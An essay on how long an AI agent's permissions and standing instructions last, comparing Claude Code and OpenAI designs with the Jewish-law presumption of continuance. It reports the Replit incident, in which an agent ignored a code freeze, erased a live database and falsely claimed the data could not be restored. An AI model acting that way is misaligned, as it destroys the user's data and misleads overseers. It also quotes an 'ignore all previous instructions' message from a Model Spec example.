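# Whether an AI agent should presume that a permission or instruction is still in force

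## How an AI agent is given a permission and how the permission can end

An AI agent is a computer program that connects a language model to tools, so that the model can act as well as answer. It can read files, run commands, search the web, send email and, if its user allows it, spend money. The user is usually the agent's principal, the legal term for the person on whose behalf an agent acts. Because an agent works alone much of the time, its principal has to say beforehand what it may do, and the agent keeps acting on that permission after the principal has turned to other things. By then, the principal may have had second thoughts, or the facts may have changed. People have long asked whether a human agent may still rely on the permission in such cases, and the developers of AI agents now have to settle the same question in software.

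### Long sessions and a long errand

Anthropic describes the work of its programming agent, Claude Code, as a loop in which a Claude model gathers context, takes an action, checks the result and repeats until it has finished the task. An ordinary program called the harness supplies the tools, carries out the model's requests and stops to ask the user when its settings require it. The harness enforces some permissions, while others reach only the model, as text for it to read.

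A turn runs from the user's message to the end of the agent's response and can contain any number of actions. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A session is a saved conversation made of many turns, which the user can close and reopen days later. When a session outgrows the amount of text the model can hold, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. This step, called compaction, can drop something the user said.

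Some agents also carry their work across sessions. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of the research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call an agent always-on if its behaviour depends on state it accumulated before the present task, even if it doesn't run continuously. They count permissions and credentials, along with memories, as part of that state, and point out that a stored credential can grant access "long after the user intended it to lapse".

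Such agents are now consumer products. OpenAI launched its dots in September 2026 and opened them to a cheaper subscription on December 2. The December announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities", such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot keeps working between conversations, and the user chooses what it may do on its own and can pause it. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported that dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager, and that American subscribers on the cheaper plan can now make purchases inside ChatGPT, with their approval.

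In an ordinary case, Dana tells an agent on Monday to renew her software subscriptions as they fall due, up to $200 each, and not to email any supplier without showing her the text first. She then travels and sends no further messages.

### What Dana said

Dana's "Renew as they fall due" is a standing instruction, a direction meant to govern many future actions. She also lets the agent spend up to $200 at a time, which is a permission, a principal's statement that the agent may do something it would otherwise have to ask about. Her words about email are a restriction, an instruction not to do something, or not to do it without asking first.

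A single rule about how long a user's instructions last doesn't suit both permissions and restrictions, because the agent does less when a permission ends and can do more when a restriction ends. If the agent wrongly drops the permission, a subscription lapses and Dana loses the use of some software, whereas if it wrongly drops the restriction, a supplier receives a letter she never saw. An agent that treats old instructions as ended whenever it is in doubt will be cautious about spending her money, but it may recklessly send letters she hasn't seen.

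A permission also has a scope, meaning the actions, objects and amounts it covers, and a duration. Ding and colleagues count time as part of scope, but in practice someone can specify what a permission covers without saying how long it lasts. Dana was fairly careful about scope. She named the kind of purchase and capped the amount of each one, but she set no cap on the total, so her wording allows ten renewals at $190 each. She did not specify a duration.

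### How permission reaches the agent

Dana used the simplest channel, a sentence in conversation. The model reads the sentence, but no other part of the system has to act on it. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes a case from July 2025 involving an agent on the programming platform Replit. The user had repeatedly declared a code freeze, but the agent ran a destructive command against the live database and erased records for about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrongly told the user that nobody could restore them. The slides point out that the freeze had only been stated in words, while the agent still had working credentials.

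The user can also give permission by answering a permission prompt. The harness stops before an action, shows it to the user and waits for an answer. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists choices that include "Allow once" and, for some personal accounts, "Always allow".

A lasting answer is saved as a rule, and the user can also write rules directly into the settings. Claude Code has allow rules, ask rules, which require a prompt, and deny rules. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, so an allow rule cannot make an exception to a broader deny rule. Anthropic states that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. What the user writes in conversation, or in the file of persistent instructions that the model loads at the start of each session, affects what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code allows.

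The last channel, an access token, lies outside the conversation. It is a string of characters that an outside service, such as a bank or a mail provider, issues and then accepts as proof that the holder may use an account. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* describes how the user sets this up by choosing an account and reviewing the access that the app requests. The user and the outside service then determine how long the access lasts. OpenAI warns that changing an app's permission in ChatGPT does not revoke access already granted at the provider; to revoke it, the user has to disconnect the account. So if Dana told her agent to stop paying suppliers, the token for her billing account could still work. A working token is therefore not evidence that she still agrees, which matters especially when the agent has lost touch with her.

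### Four endings and three moments

A permission can end when the agent completes the task, when the principal revokes the permission, or when it expires at a time or event fixed when the principal gave it. Circumstances can also change in ways that make it doubtful that the principal would still agree, even though she has not revoked the permission.

Dana's errand has no natural completion, because subscriptions keep falling due, and she set no expiry. She can revoke the permission at any time, but the agent will carry on until it has notice, meaning information that the permission has ended or that a relevant fact has changed. Suppose that on Thursday the agent finds a design tool up for renewal at $195, when last year it cost $90. The price is within Dana's limit, but she might not want the tool at that price. Completion, expiry and revocation are events that someone could in principle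 look up, whereas a change of circumstances requires a judgement about what Dana would want. The obvious way to check that judgement is reconfirmation, which means asking her whether the permission still holds, but she is not answering.

A permission also has to hold at three different moments. Dana gives it on Monday. On Thursday the agent relies on it, deciding that her message covers this renewal. The action takes effect when the supplier charges her card, perhaps some hours later. Her consent can be valid at one of these moments and gone by the next. Computer security calls this gap time-of-check to time-of-use. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the term to AI agents, for cases where an agent validates something external, such as a file, and it changes before the agent uses it. The paper's definition covers files and the responses of other programs. A principal's agreement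 can also change between the check and the use, and it is harder to check because no program can read it directly.

The UT Austin lecturer closes the gap by limiting each approval to one exact action. On this view, approving a goal does not approve every way of reaching it. The agent prepares the action, with its targets, values and timing, and a human approves only that. The approval can be used once and expires, after fifteen minutes in the sample code. Just before execution, the program checks that everything the human saw is still true. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

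Dana approved a goal. She could hardly have approved anything more specific, since nobody knew on Monday what Thursday's renewal would cost, and the lecturer's design would need her at a keyboard shortly before each payment. The lecturer also forbids the system to treat an unavailable operator as having given permission. That rule settles cases in which nobody approved anything, but it helps less in Dana's, because she approved the goal in general terms and then stopped answering.

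### How long an approval lasts in Claude Code

Developers must decide how long each approval lasts, and they choose several different lifetimes within a single product. The table lists the main ones in Claude Code. In "auto mode", a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. In recent versions, interactive terminal sessions start in this mode.

| What the user does | What it covers | When it ends |
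|---|---|---|
| Answers "Yes" to a prompt | The action on the screen | Once the action has run |
| Approves file edits beyond the one at hand | Edits to files | At the end of the session |
| Answers "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command | Commands that match the saved pattern, in all future sessions in that repository | When someone removes the rule |
| In auto mode, says that a blocked action is allowed | The action named, unless the user grants a standing approval | After that action |
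| In auto mode, says not to do something | Matching actions | When the user lifts it in a later message |
| Sets up a recurring task within a session | Repeated runs of one prompt | Seven days after creation |

An older version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists approval of a shell command in Claude Code as lasting "Permanently per project directory and command", and approval of file edits as lasting "Until session end". The difference may come from scope. A saved command rule covers one pattern, such as the command that runs a project's tests, whereas approval of edits covers many files whose contents nobody has yet seen. Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can display everything the approval would allow. But the saved rule has no time limit, and because people work on the same project for years, it can remain in force for years unless somebody removes it.

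In auto mode the classifier reads the conversation, so it takes into account approvals and restrictions that the user states there, but it treats the two differently. Anthropic tells users to expect a stated approval to cover one action, and the user must name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. For example, "you can force-push", which permits overwriting a shared history, is not enough unless the user also names the branch. A stated restriction lasts by default, so if the user says to wait for a review before deploying, the restriction holds until the user lifts it, even if the model judges that the review has taken place. This difference is sensible given the consequences of a mistake in each direction. However, the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove it. Anthropic advises anyone who wants a hard guarantee to save a denial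 rule.

Only recurring tasks, among the standing instructions in the table, have an end date. Seven days after the user creates one, it runs a final time and deletes itself. Anthropic explains that this "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". A user who wants the task to continue beyond a week can recreate it or move it to a scheduler meant for durable work.

How a user reopens a session can affect which permissions are still in force. Claude Code has a general setting, the permission mode, that determines which actions require a prompt for the user's approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who reopens a session from the terminal by its identifier usually gets the old mode back, while one who picks the same session from the list at launch usually gets the mode a new session would have.

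Claude Code is a tool for programmers and Dana is buying software, but under these rules the duration of her Monday permission would also depend on how it was classified, which her message doesn't indicate. As a recurring task, it would expire the following Monday. As a saved rule, it would remain in force after she lost interest in the software. As a spoken approval, its duration would depend on whether "as they fall due" makes it a standing one, which it probably does, and her restriction on email would hold until she lifted it.

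There are three main positions on what the agent should do while Dana is silent. Under a presumption of continuance, the agent treats her permission as still in force until it has reason to think the permission has ended. The second position treats the permission as a lease, which ends at a set time unless she renews it. On the third, the agent should work out what Dana would want now, given everything it has learned since Monday, and treat her original words as evidence.

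## How Jewish law lets a messenger presume that the absent sender is still alive

Jewish law has a detailed version of the presumption of continuance, and its central case concerns a messenger who has lost touch with the man who sent him. The Hebrew term is *chazaka*, which here means that a person or thing is presumed to keep its last known status until someone shows that it has changed. The case appears in the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE. Later rabbis argued over it in the Gemara, which together with the Mishnah forms the Talmud.

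### The messenger and two companion cases

Under Jewish law, a man divorces his wife by giving her a document called a *get*, which he may send with a messenger. He must be alive when it reaches her. If he dies before then, the *get* is void and she is a widow. A childless man's widow must marry his brother or obtain the brother's formal release, whereas a divorced woman need not. A messenger who delivers a void *get* may therefore lead such a widow to marry someone else without the release she needs.

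According to tractate Gittin of the *Babylonian Talmud*, a messenger carrying a get (a bill of divorce) should deliver it on the presumption that the husband is alive, even if the husband was old or sick when the messenger left and the messenger has heard nothing since.

The Mishnah adds the case of a woman from a non-priestly family who has married a priest. She may eat terumah, the share of the harvest that belongs to priests and their households, but she loses this right if he dies and they have no children. If he goes overseas, she may keep eating it on the presumption that he is alive. In the last case, someone abroad sends a sin-offering to the Temple. The priests offer it on the same presumption, although they may not offer a sin-offering for a dead person.

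Hadran's *Gittin 28*, a study page with an explanatory translation, sets out the Gemara's explanation of why the Mishnah needed all three cases. From the divorce alone, one might conclude that the rule was allowed only out of necessity, since without it no husband could send a get at all. The priest's wife can usually eat other food, but if she is poor she might have none. The offering cannot be justified by need in this way, yet the priests may rely on the presumption even though, if the sender has died, they will have brought an unconsecrated animal into the Temple courtyard.

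Dana's agent is most like the priest's wife. The messenger acts once, but the wife presumes at every meal that her husband is still alive, much as the agent presumes that Monday's permission is still in force each time a subscription falls due.

Chazaka is usually understood as a procedural rule that lets people act without proof of what has happened. *How Does Chazaka Operate?*, a lecture from the Israeli religious college Yeshivat Har Etzion, traces it to the case of a priest who inspects a discoloured patch in a house. After stepping outside, he may pronounce the house impure on the assumption that the patch has not shrunk since he saw it.

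The lecture then discusses whether chazaka preserves the facts or only the ruling. A living animal, for example, is forbidden as food. Suppose someone slaughters it and nobody knows whether the slaughter was done correctly. The meat remains forbidden, but the rabbis disagreed about whether the animal makes people impure, as an improperly slaughtered carcass does. If chazaka preserves the facts, the slaughter is presumed to have been improper and the carcass is impure. If chazaka preserves only the earlier ruling, the carcass is not impure, because the living animal was forbidden as food but never impure.

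### Old age, storms and shipwrecks

Rava, a Babylonian rabbi of the fourth century, wanted to limit the messenger's rule to husbands who would probably survive. Most sick people recover, he argued, but most dying people die, so a messenger who left the husband on his deathbed could not rely on the presumption. Rava also excluded a husband who had reached eighty. His colleague Abaye objected with an early teaching from outside the Mishnah, under which the messenger delivers the get even if the husband was a hundred when he left. The Gemara first accepts this as a refutation, but then offers the defence that a man who reaches a hundred is exceptional, so the ordinary expectation no longer applies to him.

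The Steinsaltz Center's *Gittin 28a-b* (2016) compares this to the reasoning of actuaries, who no longer place someone who has far outlived the average in the usual statistical group. This is not very convincing as a claim about mortality, because the risk of dying in any given month keeps rising well past eighty. But Abaye's text concerns only age, so it doesn't refute Rava's point about the dying husband. A summary of the chapter on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, keeps the exceptions for the dying and the very old, but does not apply the second to people who have reached an exceptional age.

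Under the next Mishnah, people in a besieged town, on a ship in a storm or on trial for their lives count as alive. The presumption ends once the town has fallen, the ship is lost or the guards are leading the condemned man to his execution. The law then applies the strict rules for both the living and the dead, rather than presuming these people dead. A priest's wife must stop eating terumah, because her husband may be dead. A priest's daughter married to a man who is not a priest could eat terumah again as his widow, but she may not start yet, because he may be alive.

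In a passage from another tractate, reproduced by AlHaTorah, Abaye grants that most people on a sunken ship die, but he still treats their status as doubtful. The likelihood of death therefore matters but doesn't settle the case. Passengers are still presumed alive during a storm, even though it makes their deaths more likely. A wreck ends that presumption, but it doesn't prove that anyone has died.

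Rav Joseph, another Babylonian rabbi, also asked whether the outcome could still be reversed. In one of two versions of his ruling, a man condemned by a Jewish court counts as possibly alive and possibly dead, because new evidence may save him up to the moment of execution. A foreign court might take a bribe to spare him, but only before it seals the verdict, so after that he counts as dead.

### "Perhaps he has died" and "perhaps he will die"

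Abaye also found a text that seemed to contradict the Mishnah. In it, a priest gives his wife a get that will take effect one hour before his death, and she must stop eating terumah at once because he might die within the hour. Yet the Mishnah lets the wife of a priest who has gone overseas keep eating terumah, on the presumption that he is still alive.

Abaye's teacher, Rabbah, had first heard a slightly different version of the objection, which contrasted the messenger's get with the terumah. He replied that a woman who gives up terumah can eat something else, whereas nothing can replace a get. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Iyun in Gittin* quotes the medieval commentator Rashi as saying that if messengers had to worry that the husband had died, nobody would ever send a get, and the wives of absent men would stay chained to them. But the Mishnah also lets the wife of the overseas priest go on eating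 terumah, and she too has other food. The Gemara therefore rejected the argument that the presumption holds only where there is no alternative.

Rav Adda, son of Rav Isaac, proposed that the priest's unusual get made it certain that his wife would become forbidden, so only the time was in doubt. Rav Papa answered that she might die first. Abaye thought the two texts came from rabbis who disagreed about whether to consider the chance of death at all. He compared their disagreement to a dispute about whether a buyer of untithed wine may drink it now and set the priests' share aside later, or must fear that the wineskin will burst first.

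Rava said instead that people need not worry that an absent man has died, but must worry that he will die. A colleague pointed out that the bursting wineskin is also a future event, and that the rabbis had disagreed about it. Someone suggested that the wine was different because its owner could hire a watchman, but Rav Mesharsheya replied that the watchman would need watching too. Rava then revised his answer, saying that nobody worries that the man has already died, and that the earlier rabbis disagreed only about whether to worry that he will.

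Rava's distinction seems odd at first, as a reader pointed out to Rabbi Michael Abraham in *We Do Not Suspect That He Already Died*. If a wife must fear that her husband will die within the hour, then an hour later she should fear that he has died. Abraham answered that the reasoning was apparently legal, not probabilistic. No one can presume that a living man won't die, because he certainly will at some time, but one can presume that he hasn't died yet, because it isn't certain that he has.

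### How later commentators limited the presumption

The medieval commentator Crescas had given the same reason, and Yeshivat Har Etzion restates it as a difference between *if* and *when*. Chazaka helps when someone doubts whether a status has changed, but not when the change is certain and only its date is unknown.

One medieval ruling doesn't fit this explanation. Menachem of Joigny forbade a young girl to marry while her father was abroad, because her father had the power to betroth her and might do so while he was away. The father might never betroth her, yet Menachem compared the case to the fear that a husband will die.

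Ezekiel Landau, an eighteenth-century rabbi of Prague, explained the ruling in his collection *Noda Bi-Yehuda* by saying that chazaka applies only to the present. It lets one assume that the husband is alive now, or that nothing has changed so far, but not predict that he will stay alive or that the father will not act tomorrow. This is the more general principle, since it does not require the change to be inevitable.

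Other commentators asked how long the presumption lasts. If Abaye was right that Rabbi Judah took the chance of death into account, Rabbi Judah might require a priest's wife to stop eating terumah whenever her husband left the house. Tosafot, the medieval French and German commentary on the Talmud, avoids this by saying that even Rabbi Judah would presume the husband was alive during a short absence, and that only a long one would end the presumption. In Rava's final version nobody worries that the husband has died, so this time limit applies only under Abaye's reading of Rabbi Judah.

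*Penei Yehoshua*, an eighteenth-century commentary, argues that the presumption that a man is still alive is weaker than other presumptions because his life is bound to end. The wife of the overseas priest also has a second presumption in her favor, that whatever the law has permitted her remains permitted. A wife who has been given a get has only the first, because the get casts doubt on her right to terumah. Many later authorities disagreed and held that even a status that is bound to change supports a full presumption over a short, undefined period. One of them, the *Magen Avraham*, seems to have counted a couple of months as short.

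The law also makes an exception to the presumption that an absent person is alive, to protect people who cannot protect themselves. When a man is in captivity and his heir is a child, a relative may not take over the estate, because the captive may have died and the property may already belong to the child. Tosafot explains this as strictness about orphans' property. Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish commentator, thought that courts generally had to be more careful than private people, since a court should not produce a defective result.

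### Asking and checking

The messenger could not ask whether the sender was still alive. Another tractate considers whether a tenant who rents a house on the eve of Passover may presume that its owner has already searched it for leavened bread, as he should have by then. In the passage on Hadran's *Pesachim 4*, the rabbis ask why the question matters, since the tenant can ask the owner, and answer that it matters only because the owner is not there. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Iyun in Pesachim* concludes from this exchange that a tenant who can ask should not rely on the presumption. That condition doesn't automatically apply to the messenger, because presuming that someone has performed a duty differs from presuming that he is still alive, but the reason for the condition seems to apply to both cases.

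Some presumptions also need periodic checks. A farmer could set aside a store of produce and declare, as he ate other food, that the priests' share of that food would come from the store. *Mishnayos Gittin Perek 3 Mishnah 8* lets him presume that the store is still there. Rabbi Judah required him to check stored wine three times a year, at the seasons when wine was likely to turn to vinegar rather than at even intervals.

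If the farmer finds the store of produce gone, Rabbi Elazar's rule has him doubt only the declarations he made in the previous twenty-four hours. For wine that has turned, Maimonides counted forward from the last inspection, according to OU Torah's *3,273. Checking the Wine*. Declarations from the first three days stand, and all later ones are in doubt. A late discovery therefore leaves much more to redo under the rule for wine than under the rule for produce.

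### Similar rules in common law and Islamic law

Common law has a presumption of continuance too. In *Kennedy v. United States*, the American appeals judge Rudkin (1925) upheld an order closing a dance hall that had sold liquor during Prohibition. The government had proved sales in the first twelve days of May 1923 and did not sue until late September, but the trial court could presume that the nuisance had continued. Rudkin quoted a legal encyclopaedia saying that the inference weakens with time, at a rate that depends on how permanent such facts usually are. He added that the presumption does little more than shift the burden of proof. The equivalent principle in Islamic law is *istishab*. Iqra Online's *Principle of Istishab and Its Types* gives the example that someone who knew a garment was clean, and now has doubts, should assume that it is still clean. In the Maliki school, as *The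 Eighth Principle* explains, an absent person counts as alive until a judge rules that he is dead. Hanafi jurists, quoted in a judgment on the legal database Indian Kanoon, allowed the argument "in defence but not in attack", meaning that it can be used to resist a claim but not to establish one. A missing person's heirs therefore do not inherit from him, and he does not inherit from anyone else.

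### From the sender's life to the user's will

In discussing the messenger, the rabbis examine only whether the husband is alive, not whether he still wants the divorce, though he may have regretted it the morning after the messenger left. The Mishnah deals elsewhere with a husband who cancels the errand. Presuming that someone is alive is different from presuming that she still wants what she asked for, because death happens once, at a definite time, and somebody usually notices, whereas a person can change her mind twice in a week without telling anyone. What she wants may also depend on how the choice is put to her. Even if Dana is certainly alive, she may no longer want the design tool.

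The chapter also applies the presumption to wealth. A lender who recovers his loan from the tithes due to a poor man may assume that the man has not since become rich. Wealth is less stable than life, but it is still a fact about the man's situation, and the lender does not have to guess what he wants. The list of presumptions that Rudkin quoted goes further and includes intention and the relation between principal and agent. Common law therefore does not rule out presuming that an intention continues. The remaining question is how long such an intention usually lasts. Dana's wish to keep her accounting software presumably lasts longer than her interest in something she tried once.

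The messenger's rule fits an AI agent fairly well if the agent presumes only that Dana has not revoked the permission. Revocation, like death, is an event, and before it happens the permission has a known status that can continue. The rule fits much less well if the agent presumes that Dana would agree to the design tool's doubled price. She never considered that price, so there may be no earlier agreement to continue.

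Yeshivat Har Etzion describes a dispute over whether milk is fit to drink if the cow is later found to have a fatal defect. Tosafot would not presume that the cow was healthy at the milking, because nobody had ever established that it was. Dana's agent could reply that her $200 limit did establish her agreement to anything below it. That is a reasonable reading of her words, but chazaka can't establish whether it is also a reasonable reading of her wishes. American agency law approaches that question through what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants.

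Menachem's ruling about the absent father comes closest to a presumption about what a person wants, and it counts against relying on one. He refused to assume that the father would leave his daughter's status alone. On Landau's explanation, though, he was refusing only to presume what the father would do later. The agent could therefore still presume on Thursday that Dana has not yet withdrawn her permission, and pay that day's renewal. It would have much less support for signing a three-year contract or scheduling next year's renewals now, because both depend on what she will want later. A strict reader of Landau would also want the agent to check again that she hasn't withdrawn her permission just before the supplier charges her card.

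The condition about asking applies more strongly to Dana's agent than to the messenger, because the agent can write to her in a second, while the messenger might have needed weeks to send a question back. But Dana isn't answering, and the tenant's case depends on whether the owner is there to reply. An agent is in something like the messenger's position only after it has asked and received no answer.

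If Dana is away or a week has passed, that is a general risk like the storm, and the permission still stands. News that her company has closed would be closer to the wreck. The doubled price lies between the two and casts doubt on only one renewal. Where the presumption fails, the agent can sensibly follow a version of the strict rules for the living and the dead. It stops spending, as if the permission had ended, and keeps showing Dana its emails, as if the restriction were still in force. This can cause hardship, as it did for the two women who could not eat terumah.

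Abaye's hundred-year-old man is a worse guide. The messenger had seen the old man alive when he set out. A saved rule that has been in an agent's settings for three years hasn't been shown to be durable if nobody has looked at it since the user saved it. Three years is then only the time since anyone last knew that she wanted it.

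## The case for treating a user's instruction as still standing

Unlike the messenger in Jewish law, Dana's agent can easily ask her, so presuming that her permission continues needs another justification. The best one starts from why people give standing instructions.

### Why people give standing instructions

A standing instruction saves users from repeating themselves. For example, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, users have been able to ask ChatGPT's voice mode to translate since June 2025, and it will continue "until you tell it to stop or switch". OpenAI suggests using it at a restaurant in Brazil. A diner there would find it much less useful if it asked after every sentence whether to keep translating.

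The diner hears each translation and can stop it at once, whereas Dana is travelling and does not see the renewals. But she also relies on the agent more heavily, because once she has handed over the renewals, she has little reason to keep reminders in her own calendar. If the agent decides that Monday's message is too old and quietly stops, her accounting software lapses and she may not find out until she needs it. She would then be worse off than if she had never had an agent. This is a reason for the agent to carry on, and a stronger reason for it never to stop without telling her.

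Unattended work also stalls whenever the agent waits for an answer. OpenAI accepts in its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes publicly how its models should behave, that confirming every step of a complex task "would often be impractical". Suppose an agent is filing three hundred receipts overnight and stops after the twelfth to ask whether last month's categories still apply. The user answers in five seconds at breakfast, but the other 288 receipts are still unfiled. OpenAI also warns that people who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything.

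Another argument is that the user should decide when an instruction has ended. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an explainer from March 2026, says the company wants its models to follow applicable instructions even when some people would disagree with the result, and gives human autonomy as a reason. This reasoning could also apply to how long an instruction lasts, since an agent that drops an instruction because it seems stale has made a decision that belonged to the user. However, if Dana has changed her mind, continuing to spend her money does not respect her autonomy. The argument works best when she knows that the agent will continue until she stops it, and can easily stop it.

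### What a user's silence shows

If Dana could have objected and hasn't, her silence is some evidence that she still agrees. How strong it is depends on how likely she would be to speak up if she did object. Suppose that in 100 cases like hers, 20 users no longer want the renewal. If four in five of those users would say so, 16 object. The other four stay silent, as do the 80 who still agree, so four of the 84 silent users, just under 5 percent, don't want the renewal. But if all 100 are on a boat with no signal, none can object, and the proportion stays at 20 percent.

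A user may be silent because they are away, and then their silence is no evidence either way about consent. If Dana has no signal, ten unanswered receipts are no better as evidence than one, because the same absence explains them all.

A defender of the presumption can reply that it rests on the permission Dana gave on Monday, not only on her silence since, and that the agent has no sign she has withdrawn it. Her absence makes her silence uninformative, but it gives the agent no reason to think she has changed her mind. If she gave the instruction because she was about to travel, she expected to be away while it was in force. The reply is convincing for the first week or two, but then weakens as Monday's message ages, because that message is still the only evidence of her agreement.

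Developers can make silence more informative by showing users what an agent is about to do. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that its GPT-5.4 Thinking model could present a plan at the start of a response, so that the user could redirect it while it worked. A user who reads the plan and lets the model continue has given better evidence of agreement than one who never saw it. Dana's agent could send her a list of the month's renewals, with prices, and say that it will pay each one unless she objects. This helps only if the agent can tell whether she has read the list.

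### When a later message replaces an earlier one

OpenAI's Model Spec has a procedure for deciding which instructions still apply. It ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of the developer who built the application, and the developer's above the user's. The model first gathers every instruction that might be relevant. It then sets aside any that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction, any that a later message of the same rank has superseded, and any that seem mistaken. A later instruction supersedes an earlier one if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant, for example by changing the context of the request.

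An instruction's age alone is not a reason to set it aside. A user also can't end an instruction from a higher level, such as one from the developer. In one of the document's examples, a developer has told the model to act as a maths tutor and give hints without full solutions. When the student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints.

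When a model cannot tell whether a user is asking a follow-up question or changing the subject, OpenAI tells it to lean towards "assuming that the earlier context is still relevant when plausible", using common-sense cues such as the time between messages. If someone asks for vegetarian recipes and five minutes later asks for a dessert, the model should presumably suggest one without gelatine. If they ask a month later what to cook for a visiting uncle, the earlier request is a weaker guide.

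This advice clearly favors presuming that an instruction continues, but OpenAI wrote it for conversations, and it fits a silent user less well. A model can measure the time between messages only when a second message arrives, and Dana has sent only one. Read literally, the procedure leaves her instruction in force because nothing has replaced it. The advice is also about whether earlier context is relevant, which is easier to establish than authority to spend money. The agent can treat Monday's message as relevant and still doubt that it covers a design tool that has doubled in price.

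The procedure for superseded instructions doesn't distinguish permissions from restrictions. That difference comes from another OpenAI rule, which tells the model to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. Its examples include spending money, sending emails and deleting files. When Dana's agent is unsure whether her instructions still hold, this rule gives it a reason to hesitate over a payment and to keep following her restriction on email, since an email to a supplier is hard to take back.

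These rules come from the October 27, 2025 edition of the Model Spec. OpenAI has since announced revisions in December 2025 and, most recently, on August 18, 2026. Its summary of the August revision covers relationships between teenagers and AI, false premises, a new section on capabilities and limits, and "a few other small changes". It mentions no change to the rules on superseded instructions or autonomy. The Model Spec states how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the company acknowledges in it that its released models do not yet fully comply.

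### Agreeing on the limits beforehand

In September 2025, after releasing an agent that could act on websites, OpenAI added a section on the "scope of autonomy" to its Model Spec. The section compares the assistant to a consultant working under an agreed statement of what the job includes. The agreement specifies which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, how much time, money and data access it may use, and when it must pause for approval. Because the agreement limits time, OpenAI's "scope" includes duration. Neither users nor developers can override the requirement to have such an agreement.

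A product's settings can establish the agreement. In OpenAI's example, a user has selected an option to apply code automatically and asks for a repair, so the assistant makes the change without asking again. For more complex tasks, the assistant can negotiate the agreement. For example, a user asks it to book a business trip to London on given dates, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and to pay through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the assistant sends back its plan, adding a total budget of $4,000 and a promise to finish within 24 hours, neither of which the user had mentioned.

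Dana's agent could have done the same on Monday. It might have proposed to renew her existing subscriptions up to $200 each, hold any whose price had risen by more than 25%, and continue until the end of the month. One reply from her would have settled what to do about the design tool on Thursday. The presumption is much easier to defend when the agent is continuing an arrangement whose terms the user has seen, because the agent asked its questions while she was there to answer them and it matters less if she doesn't reply later.

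After the user agrees, the assistant must stay within those limits even if it thinks going beyond them would help. Only the original user or developer can approve a change. OpenAI also requires every scope to include a "shutdown timer", after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope. The Model Spec thus combines two of the three positions, since an instruction continues without repetition but an agent's authority to act on it has a time limit. OpenAI does not specify how long the timer should run, and a period suitable for booking a trip would be far too short for Dana's renewals.

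The limits also apply when an agent delegates work, so delegation doesn't create any new permission. The main assistant must ensure that any agents it uses stay within the same scope and respect later changes, including a request to stop.

Approval can also come through another agent. Suppose a calendar agent reports that Dana has accepted the design tool's new price. Under the Model Spec, messages from tools and assistants have no authority by default, although a higher-level instruction can give them some. The report is therefore only evidence that she approved. OpenAI qualified this rule in October 2025 to let models sometimes treat a relevant tool's output as having implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Dana's agent might reasonably rely on the calendar agent's report that she is away until Tuesday. It should be more reluctant to rely on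 a report that she has agreed to pay twice as much, since a mistake would cost her money.

### Scheduled tasks and personal assistants

Consumer products already rely on the presumption when they let users set up recurring work. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes scheduled tasks that can run once, repeat at set times or in response to an event, or watch for changes. OpenAI suggests using them to check dashboards each morning and send a summary, or to update a presentation when new feedback arrives by email. Users who schedule a morning summary don't want to request it again each day.

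These two tasks carry different risks. If the user has lost interest in the dashboards, the agent produces a summary that nobody reads. The agent revises the presentation whenever someone sends feedback, so other people influence when and how it uses its permission. A user who set up the task while three close colleagues were commenting may not want it to continue after the draft has gone to a client. The Next Web reports that users decide what the agent can access, when it checks in and when it needs approval. Those settings help most if the user anticipates such changes when setting up the task.

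OpenAI's dots rely more on continuing permission, but American subscribers on the cheaper plan must still approve the purchases they can make inside ChatGPT. A developer can therefore presume that a user's general instruction still stands without presuming that she agrees to each payment. Under that arrangement, Dana's assistant would keep tracking her renewal dates while she travelled, but would wait for her approval before buying anything. She would avoid unwanted charges but might lose software she needed.

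Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives an example close to Dana's. An agent that helps manage expenses finds that a company is spending too much on software subscriptions. Anthropic expects the company would want a person to approve any cancellations or downgrades before the agent makes them.

In the example, a presumption of continuance supports renewing Dana's accounting software at the usual price, because that continues an arrangement she chose. If the agent cancelled the software because she rarely opens it, it would be replacing her decision with its own, which Monday's message alone doesn't justify. The design tool is a harder case, because renewing it continues her use of the tool but changes what she pays.

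### From how long to how much

Critics can therefore object that the presumption makes it too easy for an agent to assume that a permission still in force also covers the action it is about to take. The agent correctly presumes that Dana's permission is still in force, and then concludes that it may pay $195. But the permission could still be in force without covering this payment. OpenAI gives a crude example of misreading what an instruction covers, in which a user asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and it deletes all the files.

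The agent's spending can gradually move beyond what Dana meant to allow, even if no one misreads her instruction. A supplier might merge the design tool into a larger package and call the new contract a renewal. A colleague might sign Dana up for six more services, which then fall due one after another. Each payment could stay below $200, yet the agent would soon be buying a collection of software that she never considered on Monday. Presuming that her permission still stands would make this spending look more authorised than it was.

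The best reply is that the agent should presume the permission continues with the coverage it had when Dana gave it, and then check whether the payment falls within that coverage. For most renewals the check is easy, because the product and price have hardly changed. For the others, OpenAI tells the model to take special care when an instruction seems inconsistent with what it otherwise believes the user wants, and to lean towards asking before it does anything costly.

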